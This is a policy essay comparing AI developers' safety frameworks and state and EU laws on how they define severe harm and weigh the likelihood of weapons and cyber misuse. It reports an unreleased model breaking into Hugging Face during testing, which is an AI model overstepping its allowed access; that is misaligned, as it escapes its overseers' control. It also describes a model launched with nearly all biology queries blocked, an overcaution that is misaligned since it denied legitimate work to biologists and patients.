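Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by weighing evidence rather than relying on a single test score. It adopted this approach in 2024, arguing that tests chosen in advance might miss new risks or be too strict. Earlier versions of the policy listed specific controls, but Anthropic found such lists too rigid, so the current version calls for "a strong argument" that a model is safe. Anthropic acknowledges the drawback that developers may differ widely on what makes a good risk assessment.

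Anthropic has sometimes used its judgement to apply the policy more strictly. In its 2025 trial of written plans, participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, or 2.53 times the control group's 25%. This was below the ASL-3 benchmark of 2.8 times, and every participant made critical errors, but the company applied the ASL-3 protections anyway. That was sensible, since such a small trial could hardly distinguish 2.53 from 2.8.

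The same freedom lets a company move a threshold when a model gets close to it. Version 3.3 came out two days before the safety documentation for Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic released Mythos 5 the following month. The timing does not prove that the company rewrote the threshold to suit a model, since a developer is most likely to notice a badly worded threshold when it tries to apply it. But Mowshowitz argues that companies can most easily rationalise a change at that point, so the bar for making one should be much higher. He expects AI companies to ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act on an obvious danger even if no threshold covers it. He also thinks Anthropic's release decisions have been good so far.

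Version 3.0 made a more basic change in February 2026. Anthropic had previously committed to reducing its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. The company says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

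For known weapons, the separation makes little difference because Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own recommendation. For novel weapons, it recommends safeguards that withstand even well-resourced attackers, with security roughly at a demanding level defined by RAND. Its own plan promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3, which Anthropic did not design to stop theft by state-backed attackers. Relative to what Anthropic thinks necessary, its firm commitment is therefore weaker for the more severe of the two threats. The argument about competitors explains why a company might refuse to pause on its own. It explains less well why Anthropic does not promise better security, which would take money and time but would not require it to leave the field.

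This reliance on judgement would be less troubling if outsiders regularly checked it. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines the company's chemical and biological assessment of a model from later in 2026. It agrees that the model probably falls below the novel-weapons threshold. (Anthropic already treats the model as able to help people with basic training make known weapons.) But the finding may depend on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers were also highly concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of these risks before release, although it had let outsiders examine a similar version of the model for other dangers.

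Under the policy, the chief executive and one other officer normally make the final decision on a Risk Report. The policy requires a full external review only if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request a review at any time but did not request one for the August report. Outside scrutiny can affect how much weight a rating deserves. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found no fault with how the February report presented its evidence on automated research, but concluded that the argument did not adequately support the "very low" rating.

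Anthropic agrees that developers should not be the only judges of their own arguments. It would prefer third parties to decide which companies must make a case that their models are safe and whether that case is good enough, probably through national regulation with similar standards of evidence across countries.

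## How OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the law decide which harms count

Anthropic describes a catastrophe without giving numbers, but OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it set the threshold this high so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms.

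OpenAI's framework is voluntary, like Anthropic's. OpenAI uses it to track three areas of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI systems that speed up AI research. The company tests new models in these areas and prepares safeguards before a model becomes dangerous. An area is tracked only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria, which OpenAI based partly on a framework from Meta.

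### Two attacks and five criteria

The table applies the criteria to two unnamed attacks. One is a conventional attack that kills ten people, like the hypothetical pathway A. The other causes an epidemic that kills at least 10,000, like the one in Righetti's model.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Conventional attack | Epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal route from frontier AI to severe harm | A route to harm, but not to severe harm | Met |
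| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for severe harm | Tests of planning help exist, but not for severe harm | Partly met |
| Severe | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost | Not met | Met |
| Net new | Impossible at that scale, for that attacker or at that cost with the tools of about 2021 | Usually not met | Met for novices |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly remedy it | Met | Probably met |

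The conventional attack isn't severe enough to count. OpenAI doesn't say whether the thousands of victims must come from one incident, but adding up attacks would change little here, since AI adds 25 deaths a year on pathway A and would take 80 years to add 2,000. Adding up matters more for cyberattacks. At Anterola and colleagues' estimate of $68 billion a year, mostly from small events, the added losses would pass $200 billion in three years. OpenAI does seem to count the volume of cyberattacks, since it lists a larger number of existing kinds of attack among the dangers.

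It is less clear whether conventional attacks meet the "net new" criterion. People already carry out shootings and bombings without AI, so the harm isn't new. But an outcome can also qualify if the attacker could not have achieved it at the same cost. GAO's investigators got plans in hours that GAO thought would otherwise take weeks or months, and a saving of that size is arguably enough. The attacks of September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, which would satisfy the severity criterion, but they wouldn't count as net new because al-Qaeda carried them out without AI. A model that let a single novice do the same would satisfy both criteria. OpenAI therefore doesn't exclude conventional attacks as a category, though nearly all of them are too small to count.

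The epidemic doesn't fully fit the criteria either. Righetti estimated that some 89,000 people could already carry out such an attack, so it is new only for people who lack their skills. The risk is hard to measure because good scores on written tests did not lead to many more successes in Active Site's laboratory. The last criterion arguably fits a bombing better than an epidemic, which develops over weeks or months while doctors and governments respond. OpenAI presumably counts epidemics because it expects "few available societal safeguards" against the worst biological agents.

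None of the five criteria concerns how many people would attempt the attack. OpenAI would track two equally severe and equally new attacks even if people attempted one every week and the other once a century. It defends part of this approach in a footnote, saying that a new kind of severe harm may call for significant safeguards even if it has never happened. That is right, but the criteria don't distinguish a plausible route with a one in a hundred chance of success from one with a one in a million chance.

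Extreme severity alone also doesn't qualify a harm for tracking under OpenAI's framework. In 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its tracked categories to its research categories, which it studies but does not yet track. It said that the materials and equipment are very hard to get, and that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. OpenAI also dropped political persuasion from the framework because the risks did not fit its criteria.

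### Where OpenAI considers likelihood

OpenAI sets two capability thresholds for each area it tracks. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route. In biology and chemistry, that means giving novices real help in making known threats, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide. A model reaches "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and must also have them during development for a Critical one.

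OpenAI takes likelihood into account mainly through its High threshold. In biology and chemistry, it associates that threshold with a greater "likelihood and frequency" of attacks with known agents. So the company considers how often attacks happen, but only in areas that have already passed its severity test.

Because the 2021 baseline is fixed, it captures the total risk added since then. If a company compared each model only with the previous one, every step might look harmless while the total kept growing. But the baseline is a poor guide to how much one company's safeguard helps, because attackers can now choose among many AI systems that did not exist in 2021.

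OpenAI deals with that problem later, when its Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, reviews the safeguards for a release. The group considers how well the safeguards work, what risk remains, and what risk other companies' models already create. If a competitor releases a comparable model with weaker protection, OpenAI may relax its own safeguards, provided that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI announces it, and its safeguards stay stronger than the competitor's.

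This allows for substitution. The last condition limits a race to the bottom, because two companies that both followed it could not undercut each other's safeguards, but a third company that ignored it could still lead both to weaken theirs.

### The April 2025 version still appears to apply

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would change the framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was doing so because one of its unreleased models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing, and because a coming model, Astra, seemed close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

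OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes changes concerning monitoring, security and the behaviour of models during training. The company did not propose new criteria or a different definition of severe harm, and it gave no date for a new version.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, using the April 2025 wording. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for a later model, came out on 17 November and has the same three tracked areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its ratings of both versions of the model as Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry.

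All this suggests that OpenAI has added new practices around the 2025 framework without replacing it. This differs from the order of events OpenAI described in 2025, when it wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one.

### How Google sets its thresholds

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) covers Google DeepMind's models. Google calls its main capability thresholds critical capability levels. To set them, it first identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm. It then defines the threshold as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow those paths.

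Google sets critical levels for misuse involving CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A model reaches the CBRN level if it helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The wording for cyberattacks is similar. The manipulation level is exploratory, and Google says it may change a lot.

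Of the company frameworks compared here, only Google's includes expected harm in its thresholds, but its phrase "severe scale" could describe either the attack or the expected toll. In the low version of pathway B, a successful attack kills a million people but AI adds only 5 expected deaths a year, so B counts if the phrase describes the attack and probably doesn't if it describes the toll. Many small cyberattacks that add up to $68 billion a year would probably count only if it describes the toll. Google gives no number for "severe", so outsiders can't tell which meaning it intends or how much harm is enough.

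Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level, to catch a model that might cross the level before the next full assessment. A model that reaches no threshold counts as acceptable without further argument. If a model does reach one for misuse, Google may release it once it judges that safeguards have brought the remaining risk down to an acceptable level. It considers:

- how well the safeguards work
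- how widely it will release the model
- what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them
- how often related events have happened and how severe they were

The last item concerns how often people attempt misuse, which OpenAI's criteria leave out. Safeguards have to be stronger if the data suggest that people often try to misuse models in this way, and can be weaker if attempts seem rare. That makes sense for common cyberattacks but is risky for epidemics, because so few attempts are on record. Google lists the record as one consideration among several, so a careful reviewer could give it little weight, but the framework has no instruction to do so.

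Google uses a similar argument about theft. For models at the CBRN level, it recommends security against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It reasons that the attackers who would gain most from such a model are unlikely to be able to steal it from a well-protected company. However, the thief and the attacker need not be the same. A government could steal the model for its own purposes and then lose control of it, and Google says that a leak could be highly damaging.

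Google sets no numerical limit on the risk it will accept. It says its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis and that safeguards should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation". It may release a model for anyone to download, with less security than it recommends, if it thinks the benefits outweigh the risks.

### Less severe harms, but only from some weapons

Version 3.1 of Google's framework introduced tracked capability levels, which extend it to "significant but not severe" harm. The only tracked level for misuse so far covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The other tracked level covers models that might undermine human control. Google says it may add more levels.

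The change therefore lowers the required severity for one class of weapons but still excludes common attacks. An attack like Aum Shinrikyo's in Tokyo might now count as significant, though that is a guess because neither "significant" nor "severe" has a number attached. A shooting like the one in Orlando, which killed more people, would still fall outside the framework because of the weapon used.

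The safeguards at the tracked CBRN level are also lighter. A model at a critical level needs a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and Google recommends a specific level of security for it. A model at the tracked level needs an assessment of the remaining risk but no safety case. This is a reasonable way to put less effort into smaller harms. Google could extend it to conventional attacks without weakening its protections against epidemics, but it has not explained why it began with CBRN weapons alone.

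### What California, New York and the EU count

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must do one of three things:

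- give expert-level help with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- commit a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

If OpenAI's "thousands" means at least 2,000 people and its "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, California's threshold is about a fortieth of OpenAI's for casualties and a two-hundredth for money. But California's definition also restricts the type of incident, which excludes some conventional attacks that would meet the threshold of 50 casualties. For example, it would not cover a chatbot that helped people plan a bombing as deadly as those at the US embassies in 1998, because people would carry out the attack and would not use a CBRN weapon.

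The same list limits which cyberattacks count. The Binance theft was more than six times the financial threshold, but it would not count if human thieves directed every important step, because the AI tool would not have acted without meaningful oversight. The single-incident rule also excludes harm that adds up over many attacks. Pathway A causes 125 deaths a year once AI is available, but no single attack kills close to 50 people.

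California's lawmakers included a test of uplift, so information from a model does not count if people can find it in a substantially similar form from a source other than such a model. The phrase "foreseeable and material" excludes far-fetched risks, but developers can judge qualitatively whether a risk qualifies, without calculating a probability.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a different definition of harm: the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, with no requirement that it come from a single incident. The bill also barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm, so they would have had to make some judgement about likelihood. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The amended act, due to take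 effect in 2027, uses California's definition, including its 50-person threshold and single-incident requirement, and drops the ban on releasing such models.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. It covers "systemic risks", which under the act are risks from the most capable models that could spread widely and significantly affect health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The code sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of losses, and the harm need not come from one incident. Companies that sign it must always assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

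Signatories also have to estimate the probability and severity of the harm, in numbers or in words, and they set their own criteria for what is acceptable. The code comes closest to requiring the comparison in the expected-harm formula, but a company could satisfy it by calling a risk "unlikely" and "severe".

### How OpenAI answers the laws

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 in response to California's law and the EU code. OpenAI (2026) said in the announcement that its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. The company therefore has two definitions of severe harm, one for its own policy and one with a lower threshold for regulators.

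OpenAI's lower threshold includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. OpenAI mentions only "fatalities", whereas California also counts serious injuries. The Tokyo sarin attack killed at most 14 people but made more than 6,000 ill. If more than 50 of them were seriously injured, the attack would meet California's casualty threshold but not OpenAI's as worded. OpenAI gives the figure as an example of what its definition includes, so the difference may be loose drafting. It would matter if staff used the narrower wording to decide what to assess.

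The lower definition has had little effect on the thresholds. OpenAI sorts risks into tiers, and tiers 2 and 3 for CBRN weapons and cyberattacks repeat the High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. This is understandable because a model that helps novices make a known biological weapon might contribute to 60 deaths or 60,000, and the company can't know which when it tests the model. As a result, a severity threshold can fall by a factor of 40 or 200 without changing which models need stronger safeguards.

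The laws changed the list of risks more than they changed the thresholds. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework, but its framework for regulators includes harmful manipulation, as the EU code requires. OpenAI has not yet set tiers for harmful manipulation and thinks monitoring after release will often work better than testing beforehand.

OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but its framework doesn't include those estimates. The framework's tiers describe what a model can do, not how often anyone would use it to cause harm. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. This sensible precaution is based on uncertainty about the model's abilities, not on an estimate of the number of attackers.

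| Framework or law | Severity that counts | Must one incident cause it? | Treatment of likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | "Catastrophic", with no number | Not stated | Helps the company choose which routes to block |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Not stated | A route must be plausible; reviewers judge the remaining risk before release |
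| Google's Frontier Safety Framework | "Severe", or "significant" for CBRN attacks, with no numbers | Not stated | Thresholds refer to expected harm; reviewers may consider past attempts |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion | Yes, for those figures | The company estimates probability for three of four risks |
| SB 53 (California) | More than 50 killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property losses | Yes | Risk must be "foreseeable and material"; no estimate required |
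| RAISE Act (New York), as amended | Same as California | Yes | Same as California |
| EU Code of Practice | Significant, wide-reaching effects, with no number | No | Companies must estimate probability, in numbers or words |

### Stating an acceptable risk in numbers

None of these documents gives a number for the highest acceptable probability of a severe attack. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), SaferAI, the non-profit that led the work on cyberattack scenarios, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. One of the most serious and widespread failings was the same gap. Companies generally did not define a quantitative risk tolerance, which is a limit on how likely a given amount of harm may be.

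The review came out before Google's version 3.1 and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, but neither has filled the gap. A risk tolerance needs both a severity and a probability, and OpenAI gives only the severity. A company that says "thousands of deaths" without a probability tells readers which disasters it worries about, but not how much risk of one it will accept.

Suppose a company decided that its model may add no more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an attack that kills at least 1,000 people. In the high version of pathway B, AI adds a 1 in 2,000 chance. A safeguard that removed 80% of that risk would leave 1 in 10,000, which is ten times the limit. In the low version, AI adds only 1 in 200,000, which is under the limit, so the company could release the model without any safeguard on B.

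A company couldn't use a stated limit to work out which estimate of the risk is right. The top of Anthropic's published range for novel weapons is 400 times the bottom, and if a limit fell inside such a range, the company still wouldn't know whether the risk exceeded it. Companies can reasonably object that a precise limit is of little use when estimates are this vague, and that it might tempt staff to choose whichever estimate passes. Still, a stated limit would let outsiders see whether a company that calls a risk "acceptable" has accepted a high risk or assumed a low success rate.

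A company could also set tolerances for more than one level of severity. Besides the limit for attacks that kill 1,000 people, it could require that its model contribute to no more than one additional attack a year that kills ten. On pathway A, AI adds 2.5 successful attacks a year, so the model would exceed that limit. An 80% safeguard would cut this to 0.5, and the model would meet it.

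## The proposal to give likelier attacks more attention

A separate limit for smaller attacks would partly answer a complaint published in TIME magazine in February 2026. In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue that AI safety work is "overly focused on a single 'lone wolf virus terrorist' model" and neglects other threats. Rebecca Hersman used to run the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction. Cassidy Nelson works at a British think tank and, with Anders Sandberg, wrote the 2020 comparison of weak and powerful attackers.

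Hersman and Nelson want developers to "also address more probable AI-enabled threats". They praise the developers' work on pandemics and don't propose dropping any of it. They would add work on improvised explosives, chemical weapons, biological agents that don't spread from person to person, and attacks by states and organised groups.

Most of these attacks are more likely only when compared with a pandemic. START's database records an average of about eight CBRN attacks and attempts a year worldwide, while the EU alone had 45 terrorist attacks of all kinds in 2025. Hersman and Nelson don't mention shootings, so only the part of their proposal about explosives covers attacks like the hypothetical pathway A.

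### What developers test for

The complaint about lone attackers was more accurate in 2025 than it is in 2026. In September 2025, Anthropic wrote that its evaluations concentrated on whether AI could help non-experts produce biological threats, although it monitored its models for other misuse. Most of the laboratory evidence also concerns novices. But Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons now describes a well-resourced team, OpenAI tracks chemistry together with biology, and Google covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Anthropic has also given some attention to states. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active chemical or biological weapons programmes, and warns that frontier AI could speed them up.

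Hersman and Nelson make a stronger case for testing each type of weapon separately. They argue that different weapons take different work to make, so a model's score on virology questions is poor evidence of how much it could help with chemical weapons or explosives. Gupta and colleagues' study of written plans, which came out five months later, supports them. The model tested gave no material uplift in biology but did in one of the other three CBRN fields, and a developer who tested only biology would have missed it.

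Coverage is still uneven. All five automated tests of weapons-related ability in Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 are biological. The company relied on expert judgement for chemistry. Two of the three chemistry experts thought the model was about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, but the third gave it 0 out of 4 for uplift.

Developers have started to test for conventional violence as well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a user's violent intentions emerge only gradually over a conversation, and others in which someone asks an AI agent to help plan an attack. OpenAI reports that Astra responded more safely than the previous model. These tests measure how often a model responds safely, but not how much an unsafe response would help an attacker.

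The TIME article's claim that AI had "collapsed the barriers" to biological weapons is too strong. The article opens with a 2023 White House briefing to which a former UN weapons inspector brought test tubes to illustrate what a chatbot had told him. A demonstration by an expert can show what Goldstein and Sastry call plausibility, but Active Site's trial, which used much better models, found no significant uplift on its main laboratory measure.

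Hersman and Nelson also argue that companies lack the secret intelligence they need to understand threats, while governments lack the companies' data on suspicious users. Anthropic agrees that governments know more about attackers' plans and intentions. Hersman and Nelson propose partnerships in which staff with security clearances would combine the two kinds of information.

However, secret information can be wrong, and officials can ignore it when it is right. Bergen, in CTC Sentinel (2026), recalls that senior US officials discounted the CIA's warnings about al-Qaeda in 2001 because they were preoccupied with states such as Iraq, and then went to war over Iraqi weapons that did not exist. A company that received only the conclusions would struggle to tell a good warning from a bad one. Hersman has since continued the work at RAND. In *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological,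 and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026) drew up a research agenda from five expert workshops. The agenda covers both states and other attackers and again calls for cooperation between sectors.

### Small plots as a warning of large ones

Hersman and Nelson also argue for watching for smaller plots because someone exploring a chemical or explosive attack "may be rehearsing for a biological attack tomorrow". Little historical evidence supports this. Aum Shinrikyo moved from biological weapons to chemical ones, and some of the plotters in Binder's data gave up CBRN weapons for conventional ones.

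The Islamic State had the best opportunity to escalate. According to Bergen, it had some 30,000 fighters, ruled more people than live in New York City, and used crude chemical bombs dozens of times, but it never built an effective programme for weapons of mass destruction. Anyone who had treated each of those bombs as preparation for something far worse would have raised dozens of false alarms. Investigating bomb plots is worthwhile anyway, and it might occasionally give warning of a larger attack, but that added benefit is not much of a reason to change priorities.

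*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, uses a similar idea to argue for worrying less about large attacks. It treats biological and cyber misuse as relatively low-stakes because small-scale misuse will probably "happen and be noticed before large-scale misuse". The argument is about models that a company runs on its own servers and can withdraw if people clearly misuse them.

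How well this works depends on how common the small cases are. If small-scale misuse is 100 times as frequent as large-scale misuse, and the company notices one small case in ten, it has about a 91% chance of noticing a small case before the first large one. If the two are equally frequent, the chance is only 9%. Cyberattacks are closer to the first situation, and Anthropic learned from the extortion campaign before it disclosed the more automated espionage campaign. Epidemics are closer to the second, since there are almost no recent recorded attempts to start one.

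The company also has to act in time. OpenAI's systems flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats before the attack, but it still happened. Withdrawing a model doesn't undo the help an attacker has already received, which matters most when the attack takes months to prepare. If anyone can download the model, the developer can neither see the misuse nor withdraw the model. And a skilled insider, like the scientist the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, may not carry out a small attack first.

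A footnote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* partly concedes the point, saying that data on past misuse are useful to a company worried about a hundred different teams if it can tolerate a few of them succeeding, but not if even one success is unacceptable. Early warning is therefore least dependable for the attacks that most concern severity-first planners.

### Mauroni's response

In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Al Mauroni finds the TIME article more interesting than the usual warnings but thinks the wider debate exaggerates the danger. Mauroni doubts that an angry loner with a high-school education could use a chatbot's information to make a weapon that causes mass casualties without dying in the process or telling anyone, and argues that such a person could more easily buy a rifle. Mauroni also challenges readers to name a terrorist group that wants to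 build such a weapon, and sees no reason why a state with a weapons programme would need a novel agent designed by AI.

The evidence so far mostly supports Mauroni's view of this kind of attacker. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes the average American mass shooter as a man in his mid-30s without special expertise or resources. But Mauroni has picked the least capable attacker in the debate, while Righetti and Anthropic are mainly concerned with people who have science degrees. Mauroni also explicitly sets aside Bruce Ivins, the government scientist who was the deadliest bioterrorist on record if the FBI was right about him, so the argument can't show that lone attackers are a negligible risk.

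Many terrorists are also better educated than Mauroni's loner. Bergen describes a 2006 study of 79 jihadists behind five major attacks, which found that more than half had been to university and more than half of those had scientific or technical degrees. But they belonged to organised plots, and engineering was their most popular subject, so the study is better evidence about groups than about lone biologists.

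Mauroni would rather gather intelligence on hostile states and groups, and improve laboratory security, than regulate AI. Mauroni also asks how much the US government should spend on such a remote possibility when a natural pandemic is much more likely. That is a fair question about a government's budget, but an AI developer's safeguards team can't prepare hospitals for a pandemic, so the developer has to choose between ways of making its own product safer.

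Mauroni also predicts that the partnerships Hersman and Nelson want will never happen. Limited ones already exist. Anthropic has worked with US and British government institutes that test its models before release. Sharing secret intelligence would be a much bigger step, and Mauroni may be right that this won't happen. All three writers think the lone attacker with a virus gets too much attention, but Hersman and Nelson would add work on other threats, while Mauroni would mostly do less about AI.

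### The case for putting severity first

People can put severity first even if they think an extreme attack is unlikely. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie compared the cost of saving a year of life by reducing biological attacks of different sizes. They imagined spending $250 billion over a century to bring the world's health systems up to minimum international standards. They assumed this would cut deaths from most biological attacks by 20% but reduce the risk of human extinction by only 1%, because an attacker capable of causing extinction would probably design the disease to defeat medical treatment.

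| Type of biological attack | Expected number per century | Deaths per attack | Cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | 100 | 1–10 | $25 million–$250 million |
| Event | 10 | 100–1,000 | $2.5 million–$25 million |
| Disaster | 1 | 10,000–100,000 | $250,000–$2.5 million |
| Extinction | 0.0000016–0.02 | Everyone | $0.13–$1,600 |

Preventing extinction looks so much more cost-effective because Millett and Snyder-Beattie count everyone who might live over the next 1.6 million years. They also tried discounting future lives by 1% or 5% a year, which removes nearly all of that value. They treat $100,000 per year of life as a reasonable price for health care in rich countries. With discounting, the cost stayed below that only under the highest of their three risk estimates, which came from an informal survey at a 2008 conference. Under the other two, it ranged from $110,000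 to $16 million. That is still less than the cost of preventing the smallest attacks in the table, but the result is much weaker.

The table compares biological attacks only with each other. Its small incidents kill between 100 and 1,000 people in a century, while the Islamic State's Nigerian faction was responsible for 384 deaths in 2025 alone. The calculation therefore can't show that epidemics deserve priority over bombings. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also accept that police work might prevent small attacks much more cheaply than better hospitals would, though they expect someone could find equally large savings for the extreme risks.

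They call their probabilities guesses, and one important input "somewhat arbitrary", but argue that uncertainty is no reason to relax. Suppose a calculation puts the annual risk of a catastrophe at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the calculation is badly wrong and the true risk is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about 11 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. This reasoning is correct, but it would work for any imagined catastrophe, so the 1% estimate also needs supporting evidence.

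In *Catastrophic AI misuse*, the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours worries most about engineered pandemics because they could threaten human survival. It thinks that even the worst cyberattack would not do so directly. It also fears that AI will speed up science so much that new weapons arrive before institutions can adapt. Countries had time after 1945 to develop norms against using nuclear weapons. Police and developers can learn from each failure to stop a common attack. Extinction would leave nobody to learn, and although people could learn from a terrible epidemic, no later improvement could make up for the scale of the deaths.

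This is a good argument for attention to severe outcomes, but not for concentrating on lone attackers. 80,000 Hours thinks large companies and governments are more likely than terrorists to control AI that can create new weapons of mass destruction, which is close to Hersman and Nelson's view.

Another reason for a developer to start with the most severe attacks is that existing defences against them may be weaker. Police and intelligence services already work on shootings and bombings, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie suspect that governments have neglected extreme biological risks despite spending heavily on counterterrorism. An extra month's work may achieve more where fewer people are working. This argument is weaker if AI speeds up planning, as it did in GAO's test, because the police then have less time to step in.

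### Neglect of probability

The homeland security review in the first section accused officials of "probability neglect", a term the legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced after the September 2001 attacks. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) argues that when people feel strong emotions, they think about how bad an outcome would be and hardly respond to how likely it is. For example, it would make little sense to pay $100 to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $900, and then pay the same to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance, which is a hundred times smaller. *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2003) adds that terrorists understand this and can create fear far out of proportion to the expected harm.

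A man-made plague is the kind of vivid disaster Sunstein has in mind. One way to check for neglect of probability is to ask whether a recommendation would change if the probability were a hundred times lower. Millett and Snyder-Beattie pass this test, because every cost in the last row of their table would be a hundred times higher, but someone who argues only that an epidemic could kill millions does not. Sunstein also warns that people who neglect probability sometimes treat a real risk as if it were zero. Dismissing AI-assisted epidemics because none has happened would be an example.

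Sunstein's work also supports focusing on the worst outcomes in some cases. A footnote in the 2002 essay excludes cases where nobody can assign probabilities, in which people "might do well to focus on the worst case". *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) supports extra precautions against both irreversible and catastrophic harms. *Averting Catastrophe* goes further and argues that governments may need the "maximin" rule when they lack important information and the worst outcome is terrible enough. The rule is to choose the option whose worst possible result is the least bad.

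AI-assisted epidemics fall between the two cases. Forecasters do give probabilities, but the top of a range can be hundreds of times the bottom. Using even such rough numbers is probably better than following maximin, because a developer who followed that rule strictly would make any sacrifice to make the worst case slightly less bad. It is also unclear whether answering biology questions or blocking them has the worse worst case, since blocking them might delay a treatment for a natural pandemic. According to Lawfare, many scholars of regulation think precaution may be justified when the risk of catastrophe is "nontrivial". That condition is sensible, but applying it takes at least a rough estimate of probability.

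### Do the safeguards compete?

Some safeguards help against both common and severe attacks. OpenAI combines warning signs from a user's separate conversations, and has trained Astra to refuse more requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. Making a model harder to manipulate also helps, whatever the attacker's goal. Account monitoring should work best against impulsive people who say what they are planning. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research, so monitoring alone is a weaker defence against them.

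Other safeguards work mainly against one kind of attack. Blocking biology questions or screening orders for synthetic DNA does nothing to prevent a shooting. Training a chatbot to detect when a conversation is drifting towards violence will help mainly against conventional attacks. A developer with limited money and staff has to choose how much of each kind to build.

Wrongly refused requests are the most visible drawback. Anthropic deliberately launched Claude Fable 5 with "almost all biology queries blocked" and sent those questions to a less capable model. Mowshowitz called the blocks "sometimes comically" broad. In August 2026 the company narrowed them, which reduced diverted biology requests by about 85% in its tests. If the narrower blocks catch harmful requests as well as the old ones did, most of the original blocks added no protection. Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional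 biology research after the change.

Anthropic defends the broad launch on the grounds that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. The burden of refusals fell on biologists, doctors and people asking about their own test results. That burden would have been just as heavy if Anthropic had ignored bombings, and it didn't stop the company from refusing questions about bombs. Guarding against the likeliest attacks therefore hardly competes with guarding against the worst ones over refusals. Better training can also reduce refusals of harmless requests, since OpenAI found that Astra refused fewer of them than earlier models while handling harmful requests more safely.

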